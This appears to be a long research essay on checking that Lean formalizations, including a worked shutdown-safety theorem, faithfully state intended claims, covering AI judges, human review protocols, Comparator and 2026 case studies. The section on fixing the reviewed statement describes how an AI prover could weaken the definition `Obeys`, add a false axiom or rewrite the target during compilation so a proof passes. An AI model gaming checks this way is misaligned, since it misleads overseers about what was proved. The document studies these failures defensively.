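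AI judges are much better at deciding whether a statement is faithful than at finding everything wrong with it. *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* reports a test in which models linked phrases of the informal text to parts of the Lean code and marked each link as faithful or not. The overall verdicts implied by GPT-6 Astra's links were right 93.1% of the time, averaged over faithful and unfaithful statements. But it found every defect in only 34.3% of the unfaithful statements, and in only 4.5% of those with two or more defects. When it missed a defect, it had usually not linked the defective phrase to anything. A team that repairs the one defect its judge reports will often leave another behind. Running the judge again may not help much, since nearly two thirds of the defects, averaged over eight models, went unnoticed in all three runs.

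The diagnosis can also depend on how the prompt is worded. In the experiment on Texas law, GPT-5.2 had to identify the step of the round trip that first lost the meaning. It chose the first translation for 84% of the failed traffic rules when prompted to examine the steps in order, and for 9% when prompted to consider them together.

AI judges often fail to flag ambiguous claims. The researchers withheld the surrounding text from the 85 pairs whose verdict depends on it, which made "undecidable" the right verdict. GPT-6 Astra gave that verdict in 28.2% of cases and otherwise chose a reading without flagging the ambiguity. A judge that receives only "the agent does not resist shutdown" will probably do the same.

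### Shared blind spots

*AIProver* uses one model to write back-translations and a different one to judge them, and claims that the judge therefore does not share the writer's blind spots. Research on other tasks suggests this is too optimistic. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models give the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question when both are wrong. Models agreed more often if they came from the same developer or had the same base architecture, and also if they were more accurate. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) likewise found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), even two different kinds of judge tended to be wrong about the same items, and using more expensive models did not change this.

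None of these studies tested judgments about Lean statements, so nobody knows how strong the effect is there, but it could matter a lot. Suppose each of two judges misses 10% of unfaithful statements. If their errors are independent, both miss only 1%. If the second judge instead misses half of the statements that the first misses, both miss 5%. Zhang and colleagues require two judges from different companies to accept a statement, which is safer than relying on one judge, but by an unknown amount.

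Using a different model can still help. When Amrollahi and colleagues had Claude rather than GPT-5.2 diagnose the errors in GPT-5.2's translations, 136 of the 150 traffic rules ended up passing the round trip, up from 124. The round trip measures agreement between two formal versions rather than faithfulness, but the increase suggests that Claude detected problems that GPT-5.2 had missed.

The hardest errors to detect are the ones all the models share. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out that if a shared error is internally consistent, comparing the models' answers reveals no contradiction. Suppose the translator and the judge both take "resisting shutdown" to mean disabling the button. The translator writes a definition about the button, the back-translator reports that the agent never disables its button, and the judge agrees that this is what the claim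 means. Renaming the symbols would not help, because the back-translation is already accurate.

The judge needs information that does not come from the models. The author can give it the full written claim and the seven test cases instead of the one-line version, and ask whether the back-translated statement allows or forbids each case. If the back-translated statement is "the agent never disables its button", the judge should answer "allows" for the agent that lies to its operator. The author's table lists that case as "forbid", so the author can see the mismatch even if every model shares the narrow reading of "resist".

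## Human review of the statement and its definitions

Automatic tests leave most of the checking to people. Che, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *ProofPatch*, searched 1,527 labelled Lean statements for counterexamples, contradictory assumptions and unnecessary assumptions. Between 88% and 96% of the statements these tests flagged were unfaithful, but the tests flagged only 5% to 8% of all the unfaithful statements. The rest were true and consistent, but about the wrong thing. Only someone who compares the Lean text with the claim can notice this, and they first have to know which parts of the file to read.

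### What a reviewer has to read

Because a theorem's meaning does not depend on its proof, a reviewer can build a reading list as follows:

1. Start with the theorem's statement, including all its assumptions.
2. Add every definition that the statement mentions.
3. Add every definition that those definitions mention, and continue until only definitions from Lean or Mathlib are left.
4. Add every axiom on which the proof relies.

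Here is a version of the shutdown theorem, in which `World agent run` means that `run` is a possible history of the agent in the modelled world:

```
theorem agent_obeys :
    ∀ run, World agent run → Obeys run :=
  obeys_of_invariant agent_invariant
```

Reviewers need to read six items: the statement, `agent`, its type `Policy`, `World`, `Obeys` and `Moment`. They can skip `obeys_of_invariant` and `agent_invariant`, which appear only in the proof, even if these lemmas rest on 100,000 lines of code. If the agent is a neural network, its definition could contain billions of numbers that nobody can usefully read. Reviewers can then only check that these numbers match those in the deployed system.

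The command `#print axioms agent_obeys` lists the axioms that the theorem depends on. Three axioms are standard in Lean, and `sorryAx` means that the proof has a gap. Reviewers should treat any other axiom as an extra assumption of the theorem. For example, the proof could use the axiom "The operator always notices a fault" even if the statement doesn't mention it.

Reviewers who read only the source text can also miss part of the statement. A `variable` line far above the theorem can add an assumption to it. Lean also fills in details that the writer leaves out, which is how a model came to count groups using the wrong multiplication. The tools from Che and colleagues and from *MechAlign* (2026) therefore work from the elaborated statement, which includes all these details. Reviewers should read it alongside the source.

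The list grows quickly when the claim needs new definitions. The full written version of the shutdown claim would add at least these:

| Words in the claim | New definitions to read |
|---|---|
| "every environment on the attached list" | states, observations, actions, environments, the list itself |
| "with probability at least 0.999" | the probabilities of the possible histories |
| "an authorized operator" | operators, their beliefs, authorization |
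| "were to press the button" | the button, whether it works, the effect of a hypothetical press |
| "every program it has started would stop within ten seconds" | time, starting a program, stopping |
| "does not deceive the operator about anything relevant" | messages, deception, relevance |
| "does not deliberately provoke a press" | intention, provocation |
| "every agent it creates … meets the same conditions" | creation, and a condition that refers to itself |

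That makes 22 definitions, and most would need smaller ones of their own.

Yanahama and Sannai (2026), in *Lean Atlas*, wrote a program that extracts the reading list from a Lean project. Their results show how much the length depends on what Mathlib already defines. The middle column counts everything in the project that the theorem or its proof uses:

| Theorem | Used, including in the proof | To read |
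|---|---|---|
| Carleson's theorem on Fourier series | 1,963 | 5 |
| A version of the prime number theorem | 309 | 1 |
| A constructed random process is a Brownian motion | 227 | 14 |
| A lemma about a digital signature scheme | 25 | 18 |

For the prime number theorem, a reviewer has to read only the statement, because Mathlib defines all its terms. The signature project defines most of its own terms, so its reviewers have to read almost everything, and the same would probably be true of an alignment project. The number of definitions is only a rough guide to the work, since one definition of deception may take longer to check than ten about prime numbers.

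Reviewers have to check every definition that a theorem statement depends on, because a shorter list can miss errors. *EconCSLib* (Garg, 2026) describes a Lean library with 20 fully formalized research papers, most of them by Garg. Each paper has a short interface file that contains its definitions and theorem statements, and Garg writes that people need to check only the statements in this file. Reviewers can skip lemmas outside the file, but they can't skip all the definitions outside it. A definition in the interface file can use definitions from the shared library, which AI wrote and which, as Garg acknowledges, people have not validated.

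### Expert review and AI audits in AnnalsChallenge

AnnalsChallenge provides the best available evidence of what expert reviewers miss. Browning and colleagues rated the main theorems of 207 papers from 1 to 5 by how hard they would be to state in Lean. They then formalized 50 of them by hand. Thirty-six of the 50 were rated 1, meaning that Mathlib already contained every definition, and none was rated above 3. They then reviewed each statement in depth for wrong edge cases, missing assumptions, and other departures from the paper.

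After that, Claude Fable 5 audited every file, followed by GPT 5.6 Sol Ultra and then Claude Fable 5 again. The prompt told the auditors to look for subtle errors in the theorem and its definitions, to test special cases, and to report any unexpectedly simple proof or disproof. People then checked the findings:

| Result of the audits | Papers |
|---|---|
| No issue of mathematical significance | 32 |
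| Mistake in the formalization | 11 |
| Assumption missing from the published theorem, which is false without it | 7 |

The missing assumptions are nearly all trivial. One theorem about polynomials allows zero variables, and fails in that case because a matrix with no rows has no positive eigenvalue. Another, about random polynomials of degree n, is false for n = 2. The human reviewers had already caught slips in two other papers, one of which defined a constant as the "least" number with some property instead of the greatest. So human reviewers caught the slips in two of the nine papers with known slips in print, and the AI auditors caught those in the other seven.

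The 11 mistakes are more worrying, because the team itself made them. The reviewers included mathematicians with experience in Lean, and most of the statements needed no new definitions, yet about one in five statements contained a mistake after review. With only 50 statements, the 95% confidence interval is 13% to 35%. Browning and colleagues do not describe the 11 mistakes, so readers can't tell how many made a theorem too weak.

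The result is good evidence for adding an AI audit after human review, but not for replacing human review with one. The auditors started only after people had corrected the errors they noticed, and the auditors might not have caught all of those errors themselves. Browning and colleagues do not report how many false alarms the auditors raised, or how much the second and third audits added to the first.

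Both people and AI may have missed some errors. The statements have been public since August 2026, and provers had proved 40 of them by October 2, but nobody has found another misformalization. The proofs show that those 40 statements are true, but a true statement can still be weaker than the claim it was meant to express.

A team could estimate the number of remaining errors if people and an AI system examined the same version separately. Suppose the people find 10 errors, the AI finds 12, and 8 are on both lists. The AI found 8 of the people's 10, so it seems to catch about 80% of errors, and its 12 would then be 80% of a total of 15. The two lists together contain 14 errors, so about one is left. In general the estimate is

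total ≈ (found by people × found by AI) / found by both.

The estimate will be too low if the same errors are hard for both to see, which is likely. This calculation is not possible for AnnalsChallenge, because the audits began after the team had corrected the errors it had found.

### How far reviewers disagree

In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang and colleagues had three reviewers with graduate training in mathematics or computer science independently score Aristotle's translations of 59 textbook statements. Scores ranged from 0 to 10, and a 9 or 10 counted as faithful. Each pair of reviewers reached the same verdict on between 75.9% and 91.1% of the statements both had scored.

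Agreement was lower, at 69.6% to 74.6%, on 69 translations that compiled but that GPT-5.2 had rejected. Most of these were unfaithful, so reviewers who mostly guessed "unfaithful" would also have agreed often. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.12 to 0.27.

Which reviewers were strictest depended on the set of translations. On the GPT-5.2 agent's 67 rejected translations, Reviewer 2 was the most lenient and passed 33%, while Reviewer 4 passed 13%. On Aristotle's translations, Reviewer 2 was the strictest and passed 62%, while Reviewer 4 passed 82%. A team therefore can't correct for disagreement by identifying the strict reviewers.

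In one textbook exercise, a nonempty set of real matrices must contain the identity matrix if it is closed under products and inverses. The reviewers gave the Lean version scores of 10, 5 and 2. The Lean version is false because Mathlib defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as the zero matrix, so the set containing only the zero matrix meets every condition but does not contain the identity. Two reviewers knew or noticed how Mathlib defines the inverse.

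Other disagreements were about the scoring standard. An exercise asks for a proof that the map from x to (x, 1) is an injective homomorphism. The Lean version states only that the map is injective, because the map's type already guarantees that it is a homomorphism. The reviewers gave it 7, 10 and 6. Studying the code further would not have settled whether a property counts as stated if the type supplies it. In another case the code did not compile. Two reviewers gave it 0, as the rules required, and the third gave it 10 because the intended meaning was right.

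A majority vote does not solve the problem. Lean checks later showed that the majority had accepted at least three unfaithful translations. One assumes that a series has a sum in Mathlib's sense, which for real numbers requires absolute convergence. The textbook assumes only ordinary convergence, so the Lean theorem covers fewer series. Two of the three reviewers and both AI judges accepted it.

Experts can also be consistently too lenient. The stricter review by Zhao and colleagues overturned 56 favourable labels and no unfavourable ones. The labels came from the team behind *ReForm* (2025), which had trained its annotators and had a senior expert settle disagreements. Part of the difference comes from the stricter criterion rather than from oversights. In *Formal-Informal Mathematical Alignment through and beyond Human Annotations* (2026), people reexamined 16 cases in which an AI judge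 had reported an exact match, contrary to the human label, and found that the AI was right in 14.

### Checking a textbook

*LEAN-GAP* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) describes a project to formalize the 1,966 exercises in a graduate algebra textbook, of which 430 were complete by June 2026. The team automated most of the typesetting and translation, and found that checking the translations took the most time, even though the checkers were advanced graduate students and mathematicians with doctorates working on standard material.

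For each exercise, a contributor first rewrites the text so that a reader can understand it without the book, then writes the Lean version or edits one produced by AI. Once the Lean version compiles, a second mathematician, the maintainer, compares it with the rewritten text. The two settle disagreements in a written discussion before the statement enters the collection.

The team also used AI systems to check the statements. One exercise is to show that the inverse of a product a₁a₂…aₙ is the product of the inverses in reverse order. The handwritten Lean version kept the inverses in the original order, which is wrong in most groups, and Claude Opus 4.7 flagged the error. Aristotle found a counterexample to a faithful translation of another exercise, which is to show that, for an odd prime p and a positive integer n, (1 + p) raised to the power pⁿ⁻² does not leave remainder 1 when divided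 by pⁿ. On paper, the exponent for n = 1 is 1/p, which is not an integer, so the claim makes no sense. In Lean, 1 − 2 = 0, so the exponent is 1 and the result is 1 + p, which does leave remainder 1 when divided by p. The textbook should have required n to be at least 2.

Lee and colleagues do not report how many hours the checking took or how many errors the maintainers caught. *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* gives some idea of the time needed. Its four annotators spent about eight person-months linking phrases of 460 informal statements to the matching Lean code, including a second expert's review of every item. At 160 hours per month, that is almost three hours per item. At that pace, a file with 40 definitions would take about 110 hours, and new definitions of words like "deceive" would probably take longer.

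### A review protocol

The following procedure combines these practices. The author first gives the reviewers the written claim, the test cases with their verdicts, the list of exclusions, and a rule for what counts as faithful. The rule should specify, for example, whether a theorem stronger than the claim is acceptable. The reader in step 3 receives none of these materials.

1. **First audit.** The team runs its machine tests and an AI audit and corrects what they find. The human reviewers do not see the audit's overall verdict, since a clean result might make them less careful.
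2. **Reading list.** A program extracts the list from the elaborated statement.
3. **Reconstruction.** A reader who has not seen the claim receives only the items on the list, with meaningless names in place of words like `Obeys`, and writes down what the theorem guarantees.
4. **Comparison.** Another person compares this description with the claim phrase by phrase, and decides from the description alone whether it allows or forbids each test case.
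5. **Two signatures.** A domain expert and a Lean expert each read the whole list and record a verdict before they talk to each other. The domain expert signs that the definitions cover the right behaviour. The Lean expert signs that the code means what the description says, including library conventions and axioms.
6. **Disagreement log.** The team records every objection and what resolved it, such as a Lean proof, a new test case or a clearer claim. Nobody can outvote an objection.
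7. **Final audit.** A different AI model audits the version that both experts signed. If its findings lead to a change, the reviewers repeat steps 2 to 6 for everything that depends on the changed text.

In the flawed model where nobody ever presses the button, the reader in step 3 might write "the button starts unpressed and never changes". The person in step 4 would see that the theorem doesn't cover what happens after a press. A reader who knew the claim could easily have assumed that somebody presses the button.

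Only some of these steps have evidence behind them:

| Step | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AI audit after human review | It found problems in 18 of 50 statements that experts had finished reviewing | Supported |
| More than one independent reader | Reviewers often disagree, but nobody has measured how many errors an extra reader removes | Partly supported |
| A written rule for "faithful" | Some disagreements were about the standard, and a single strict criterion changed 56 verdicts | Partly supported |
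| Reconstruction without the claim | Mixed results when language models do it; no test with people | Mostly a reasonable guess |
| Reading list | Follows from how Lean works; no trial has compared reviewers with and without one | Sound in principle |
| AI audit before human review | None | Only reasonable |
| Separate domain and Lean experts | Individual cases, such as the matrices without an inverse | Only reasonable |
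| Disagreement log | Majorities accepted unfaithful statements, but nobody has tested a log | Only reasonable |

Teams with many statements may want a method that takes less expert time, such as the one in *ProofLoom* (2026). A person and an AI model independently rate the same Lean file, and a second expert reads it only if the ratings differ. However, nobody looks again at an error that both the person and the model missed. For a single claim that people will rely on, both experts should read everything.

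The full protocol takes four people, and Garg reports that the small number of contributors who know Lean well ultimately limits the checking of translations. A small team can have the domain expert do the comparison as well. It should still have a separate reader for step 3, who must not have written the claim or the Lean file. This reader needs to know only enough Lean to describe what the file says.

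## Keeping the checked statement fixed while the proof is written

When two experts sign a formal statement, they vouch for the text as it stood that day. An AI system may then spend weeks editing Lean files to write the proof. If it can also edit the statement, a definition or an axiom, the kernel may accept a proof of something that nobody reviewed. This can happen without bad intent, because developers reward provers for files that compile, and changing a hard theorem is often easier than proving it.

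Suppose the reviewers have approved `agent_obeys`, the theorem that in every history of the modelled world, the agent is off one moment after a press. The prover could add an assumption to the theorem itself, but anyone who reread the theorem would probably notice. A change to `Obeys` is easier to miss:

```
def Obeys (run : ℕ → Moment) : Prop :=
  ∀ t, (run t).pressed = true → (run t).running = false →
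    (run (t + 1)).running = false
```

The extra condition in the middle limits the requirement to moments when the agent is already off. An agent that runs forever and ignores every press now counts as obedient, although the text of `agent_obeys` is the same as before. The prover could do similar damage in `World`, by removing the operator. Or it could leave the theorem and all the definitions alone and add one line elsewhere:

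```
axiom shutdown_works : ∀ run, World agent run → Obeys run
```

The proof of `agent_obeys` is then the single word `shutdown_works`.

### A target file that the prover cannot edit

The remedy is to keep the reviewed text in a file of its own, the target file. It contains the theorem with `sorry` in place of a proof, and it contains or imports every definition the theorem needs:

```
import Mathlib
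import ShutdownDefs  -- Moment, Policy, agent, World, Obeys

theorem agent_obeys :
    ∀ run, World agent run → Obeys run := sorry
```

The prover may read this file but not change it. It writes its proof in a second file, and a program then checks that the second file proves exactly the theorem in the first.

Comparator, a tool from the organization that develops Lean, does this check. The user gives it the two files, the names of the theorems and a list of permitted axioms, normally the three standard ones. According to its documentation page, *Comparator*, it works as follows:

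1. It builds each file in a sandbox, which limits what the file can do to the rest of the computer, and exports the result.
2. It checks that every declaration used in the theorem's statement is the same in both files.
3. It checks that the proof uses only permitted axioms.
4. It runs everything in the prover's file through the kernel again.

The altered `Obeys` would fail step 2, and `shutdown_works` would fail step 3. An improvement to a definition would also fail step 2, and it should, because nobody has reviewed the new definition yet.

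The guarantee holds only if the user controls everything that the target file imports, so `ShutdownDefs` must be out of the prover's reach. The user must also not have compiled the prover's file beforehand, because Lean code can run programs while it compiles, and a hostile file could rewrite the target before anyone compares the two. The sandbox has to work, and the kernel has to be correct. A user worried about kernel bugs can switch on a second kernel, and then only one of the two needs to be correct.

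Running `#print axioms` on the finished proof catches some failures but misses others. In the Lean community thread *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems*, which Rute (2025) started, Niels Voss recalls that some proofs published with the AI system DeepSeek-Prover-V2 exploited a bug in an old version of Lean. When a certain search command failed, Lean sometimes filled the gap with `sorry` and gave no warning. `#print axioms` would have revealed this. But Voss also lists a 2023 demonstration in which a Lean user ran code during compilation to create a "proof" of a falsehood that `#print axioms` did not detect. Another discussion concerned an option that lets a file skip the kernel. A check that runs outside the prover's file is harder to fool in these ways.

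Some projects already review statements before accepting proofs. Lean's public leaderboard for AI provers accepts a new problem only after people have reviewed its statement, and then checks submitted solutions automatically with Comparator. The leaderboard includes the 50 theorems of the AnnalsChallenge project. Browning and colleagues report that by October 2, 2026, one company's prover had solved 40 of them and the next best system 34, so a strong prover can still prove many theorems when their statements are fixed in advance.

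*KAPPA* (2026), which describes a system for checking proofs in statistics papers, has a useful label for partial results. A theorem is "verified unconditionally" only if its statement passed review before anyone tried to prove it, has not changed since, and has a complete proof that follows the paper's route and uses only the three standard axioms. If the proof also needs a cited lemma or a fact that the paper asserts without proof, the theorem is "verified conditionally", and the system lists each such input with the step that uses it. An alignment theorem will often need such inputs, for instance that the hardware cuts the power on command. Because the statement is fixed, the prover can't add an assumption like this without requesting it, and the reviewers can then decide whether they believe it.

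### Wording and meaning

Comparator protects the target's wording, not its meaning. If the reviewers approved a definition of resistance that covers only cutting the wire, Comparator guarantees that the proof is about cutting the wire. The misleading version of Goldbach's conjecture passed every check because its author had written the target to be misleading. Rute, who argues for target files, adds that the target could be misformalized.

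*Paper2Lean* (2026) uses a team of AI agents to translate whole research papers into Lean. It freezes the interfaces between parts of a paper so that the agents can work in parallel. Every project compiled without gaps, but experts judged 21 of 494 items (4.3%) unfaithful to the source paper.

*Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, a post on the forum LessWrong, offers a wager on a more serious failure. It predicts that within a year somebody will publish an AI-generated Lean proof that passes Comparator, and that at least two experienced Lean programmers will examine it but need at least 48 hours to discover that it is flawed. The flaw could be a bug in Lean or a subtle error in the statement. For an alignment theorem with new definitions, 48 hours seems optimistic, because the author of a narrow definition may take months to notice what it leaves out.

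The protection is even weaker when the target leaves a definition for the prover to fill in, because the prover can just restate the question there, as with the Olympiad problems in miniF2F-v2c. Comparator's documentation therefore requires an additional check, possibly by a person, of whatever the prover fills in.

A team could run into this if it asked an AI system both to design a safe agent and to prove it safe. The target would then contain `def agent : Policy := sorry`, and Comparator would check only that the prover's agent has the right name and type and uses no forbidden axioms. An agent that switches itself off immediately would satisfy `Obeys`. To exclude it, the team would have to add a theorem to the target stating that the agent does some useful work, and someone would still have to inspect the agent the prover returned.

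### Fermat's Last Theorem

When a company announces a theorem with a written proof and a Lean proof, whether the formal statement is faithful to the theorem is a separate question from whether the Lean proof follows the written one. People often confuse the two, and several public cases from 2026 show why they should not.

Apart from notation, the statement at the end of Anthropic's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is this:

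```
theorem fermat : ∀ k x y z : ℕ,
    3 ≤ k → 0 < x → 0 < y → 0 < z →
      x^k + y^k ≠ z^k := ...
```

The conditions `0 < x`, `0 < y` and `0 < z` rule out the zeros that would make the statement false. Everything else is addition, powers and order on the natural numbers, so a reader who knows the symbols can confirm the statement in a minute or two. Asher (2026) reports in *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?* that the repository's checks confirm that the code proves Mathlib's own version of the theorem with only the standard axioms.

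Asher then examined how the Lean proof relates to the papers it draws on. One AI agent compared selected results with the Lean code, and a second agent challenged its findings. The Lean proof broadly follows the usual route. A counterexample to Fermat's theorem would give an elliptic curve (a curve described by a certain kind of cubic equation) with strange properties. A deep theorem shows that this curve is "modular", which leads to a contradiction.

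The details differ, starting with the word "modular". In the text that Asher used for comparison, an elliptic curve is modular if there is a suitable map to it from one of a family of standard curves. In Anthropic's code, `IsModular` means that there is a modular form f, a kind of highly symmetric function, with

aₚ(f) = aₚ(W)

for all but finitely many primes p. Here W is an equation for the curve with integer coefficients, aₚ(f) is a coefficient of f, and aₚ(W) comes from counting the solutions of the equation modulo p. Mathematicians know that the two descriptions are equivalent, but Asher did not find a Lean proof of this in the code. Other intermediate results cover only the special curves that arise from a counterexample to Fermat, while the papers prove something more general.

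None of this affects Fermat's Last Theorem, because `IsModular` appears only in the proof. The differences Asher investigated did not turn out to be errors in the papers or the code. But if somebody quoted an intermediate result that uses `IsModular` as a theorem, the definition would become part of a statement and a reviewer would have to read it. Similarly, if the next team reused a lemma from a shutdown proof, a definition of "operator" that was only a convenience in that proof could end up in their safety claim.

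### OpenAI's October release

OpenAI's 722 papers came from about 4,000 attempted problems, according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), and about half of the papers were unverified at release. Around 45% came with some Lean code. A sign error has since led to the retraction of three papers, none of which had any Lean code.

Kevin Buzzard, the mathematician who writes Xena, lists questions to ask before believing that a theorem is correct "because it was checked in Lean". He first asks what the Lean theorem states and whether it matches the theorem in the paper. The 38 or so papers whose code does not state the main theorem fail this test. They make up 13% of the 290 theorems with Lean code. Buzzard has the impression that OpenAI published before some of the formalizations were complete.

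The Lean file for the paper on Lech's conjecture states only a corollary. It is in a folder named `ComparatorChallenges`, so OpenAI had apparently set it up as a proper target file. A successful check against that target would be genuine, but a reader who knew only that the paper "passed Comparator" would wrongly think the check covered more than the corollary.

Buzzard next asks whether the code compiles, which can be hard to check for a large project. When Anthropic asked him to look at its 13 million lines of code on Fermat's Last Theorem, he put it in a sandbox in case it did something harmful, and quickly ran out of memory. He told Anthropic that he could not make any claims until he had seen the code compile. The company then lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, and the code compiled. Few people who read an announcement about a safety theorem will have such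 a machine, so they will need to know who ran the check and on which files.

For many of the OpenAI papers, nobody has yet worked through all of Buzzard's questions, though he has no reason to expect the remaining checks to fail.

A reader of an alignment claim should also ask when the target was written. If the AI system that found the proof wrote the target file afterwards, Comparator will find a perfect match, but that match is no evidence that the target states what people wanted to prove before the work began.

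### The Navier–Stokes dispute

In September 2026 OpenAI released a proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations can blow up, meaning the fluid's motion stops being smooth after a finite time. The release included about 230,000 lines of Lean. The proof allows an external force to act on the fluid. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* calls this version much easier than the one without a force. Howlett, in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, writes that the proof seems to qualify for the million-dollar prize, but only through a controversial loophole. The disagreement is about which informal problem people care about, and it would exist even if the Lean statement matched OpenAI's theorem perfectly. In November, Levent Alpöge posted a heavily AI-assisted proof for the version without a force.

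Bastounis and colleagues complain about how the written proof was turned into the Lean proof. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* cites their paper for a dispute over whether the formal statement captures the informal one, but both detailed examples in their paper are about intermediate bounds.

One example concerns a function F on a two-dimensional torus, a square whose opposite edges are joined. The written proof solves an equation for a new function N⁻¹F and needs to bound its first m derivatives. To do this it breaks F into waves, one for each pair of integers k. Each derivative that F has makes the wave for k smaller by a factor of about 1 + |k|. Solving the equation can make the wave larger by one such factor, and taking m derivatives of the result makes it larger by m more. If the bound uses m + 4 derivatives of F, the wave for k has a size of at most about

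(1 + |k|)^(−(m+4) + 1 + m) = (1 + |k|)⁻³.

In two dimensions these sizes have a finite sum, as they do for any power below −2. The Lean proof gets its bound from a different lemma, which uses the power −4 and therefore needs m + 5 derivatives of F. This makes the Lean bound weaker than the written one, but the main theorem is probably unaffected because F has derivatives of every order.

The other example is a bound on a pressure term in an argument that two solutions must be equal. The written bound depends on one measure of how far apart the solutions are. The Lean bound also depends on how quickly the difference between them varies in space, and its proof uses different inequalities. Neither bound can simply replace the other.

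Bastounis and colleagues make no claim about whether OpenAI's written proof is correct, and they accept that the Lean code shows the theorem is correct. A simple case illustrates their complaint about the written argument. They gave ChatGPT a wrong proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is at least 0 whenever x is at least −1. The proof factored the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is negative at x = 0. ChatGPT's Lean version used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and it compiled even though the written proof was wrong.

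OpenAI does not seem to have answered the criticism in public. Human formalizers also change arguments. Seewoo Lee (2026), in *(auto)formalization, but why*, describes a sphere-packing project in which the team replaced a very technical part of the published proof with a more direct argument for the same claim. This is normal practice and causes trouble only if people describe the result as a check of the original text.

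*Copying along Arithmetic Progressions Cannot Simulate Interleaving with Polylogarithmic Loss* (2026), a paper on string algorithms, shows how to avoid the misunderstanding. AI agents found the proofs and wrote the Lean code, and the human author checked the main Lean definitions and statements. The accompanying notes match every numbered statement and proof step with its Lean counterpart and list where the two differ in form, for example where Lean has an explicit constant and the paper leaves it unspecified.

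For a safety claim, the faithfulness of the final statement matters most, but the method of proof can matter too. Suppose that in the written proof, an agent leaves its button alone because it gains nothing from staying on, while the Lean proof relies on the agent being unable to reach the button. The theorem is true of this agent. But if the developers give the next version a robot arm, the Lean proof will no longer apply, and someone relying on the written proof would still think the new version is safe.

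### HumanLean and Meta's textbooks

*Millennium Prize Problems Status Update* (Cole, 2026) reports that Martin Vechev's group at ETH Zurich found inconsistencies between papers and their code in publications by OpenAI and Axiom and among 29 other AI-assisted proofs. In several cases the code followed a different method from the paper. The group then built HumanLean to produce formalizations that people can read and compare with the paper, including its assumptions and the outside results it cites. HumanLean formalized nine papers, and human reviewers found no mismatches.

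This is a promising start, but nine papers is a small sample. Even if 28% of the system's formalizations had a mismatch, a sample of nine would have no mismatches about one time in twenty.

Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, told Cole that mistakes in stating problems are serious. He is less concerned about differences in a proof's reasoning, because Lean checks the proof either way, and he doubts that another AI tool is the solution. Vechev replied, in effect, that there are too few experts to check so much material and that AI-written code is very hard to read. Both points seem right, but readability matters most in the target statement, which people have to read.

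Formal statements checked mainly by AI systems can still contain fatal errors, as a Meta project illustrates. In spring 2026 Meta announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into about 500,000 lines of Lean. Its system checked the statements for faithfulness mainly by using other AI systems as judges. For one of the books, Meta's paper reported 56% of the target statements as formalized. Bastounis and colleagues quote the reaction of Lean users, including Jack McCarthy, who looked for one of these without a fatal error and could not find any. These errors are far more serious than anything in the Navier–Stokes paper because they are in the statements.

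### When the target is mostly definitions

Fermat's Last Theorem is the easiest case for a target file because its statement is one line about numbers, it uses only Mathlib's definitions, and mathematicians have agreed on its meaning for centuries. The Riemann hypothesis is nearly as easy. Elliot Glazer wrote in Rute's thread, eleven months before Alpöge and Claude proved the hypothesis, that people had already thoroughly scrutinized Mathlib's definition of it.

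In the same thread, Timothy Chow separates such famous conjectures from a "random" theorem in a new preprint. Chow thinks it is very hard for an ordinary referee to check that the Lean version of the preprint's theorem matches the written one, even if the author is honest and helpful, and suggests dealing with the famous conjectures first. An alignment team cannot postpone the problem, because its theorem is always like the one in the preprint. In the shutdown example, the theorem takes two lines and its definitions take the rest of the file. The full written claim needs at least 22 definitions. Almost everything that could go wrong is in `ShutdownDefs`.

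The team should freeze the definitions together with the theorem. It should record the exact versions of Lean and Mathlib, because a later version of Mathlib may define a term differently. It can also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the target files, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single character. If the agent is a neural network, the fingerprint should cover its weights too, so that people can later check whether the deployed agent is the one in the theorem.

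Comparator accepts several theorems at once, so the target can include the tests that the definitions have to pass:

```
theorem press_possible :
    ∃ run t, World agent run ∧ (run t).pressed = true := sorry
theorem bad_case : ¬ Obeys badRun := sorry
theorem agent_obeys :
    ∀ run, World agent run → Obeys run := sorry
```

The prover must now prove all three theorems. In a model without an operator, it could still prove `agent_obeys` but not `press_possible`, so the check would fail. The altered `Obeys` from the start of this section would make `bad_case` impossible to prove, because `badRun` never stops running. The extra theorems add little work, and they protect against mistakes by the reviewers as well as changes by the prover.

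The fixed statement will sometimes need to change. The prover may find a counterexample, or discover that a definition is too awkward to use. It should then report the problem and propose a change, and people should decide whether to accept it. They have to be most careful here, because the whole team wants the proof to succeed and nearly every proposed change will make the theorem easier. For each proposed change, somebody should look for an agent that the old definition excluded and the new one allows. Any such agent belongs in the table of test cases, with a verdict from someone not working on the proof.

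## Alignment theorems already written in formal terms

Several researchers have written alignment claims in Lean or in precise mathematics. Reading two of these claims line by line reveals the same kinds of error that auditors found in mathematics benchmarks: vacuous conditions, definitions that hold for everything, and a reversed implication.

### Aligned preferences in Lean

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem of 1944 explains why economists model rational agents as maximizing expected utility. It is about an agent's preferences between lotteries, which assign a probability to each possible outcome. If those preferences satisfy four axioms (completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence), there is a utility function such that the agent considers lottery p at least as good as lottery q exactly when p has at least as high an expected utility as q. *From Axioms to Algorithms* (Li,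 2025) presents a Lean version of the theorem and adds definitions for AI alignment. Li is the only author and does not mention help from an AI system.

The textbook continuity axiom is about three lotteries with p ≻ q ≻ r. It requires some mixture of p and r to be better than q and some other mixture to be worse. Slightly abbreviated, Li's version is this:

```
continuity : ∀ p q r, pref p q → pref q r → ¬ pref r p →
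  ∃ α β, 0 < α ∧ α < 1 ∧ 0 < β ∧ β < 1 ∧
    strictPref (mix p r α) q ∧ strictPref q (mix p r β)
```

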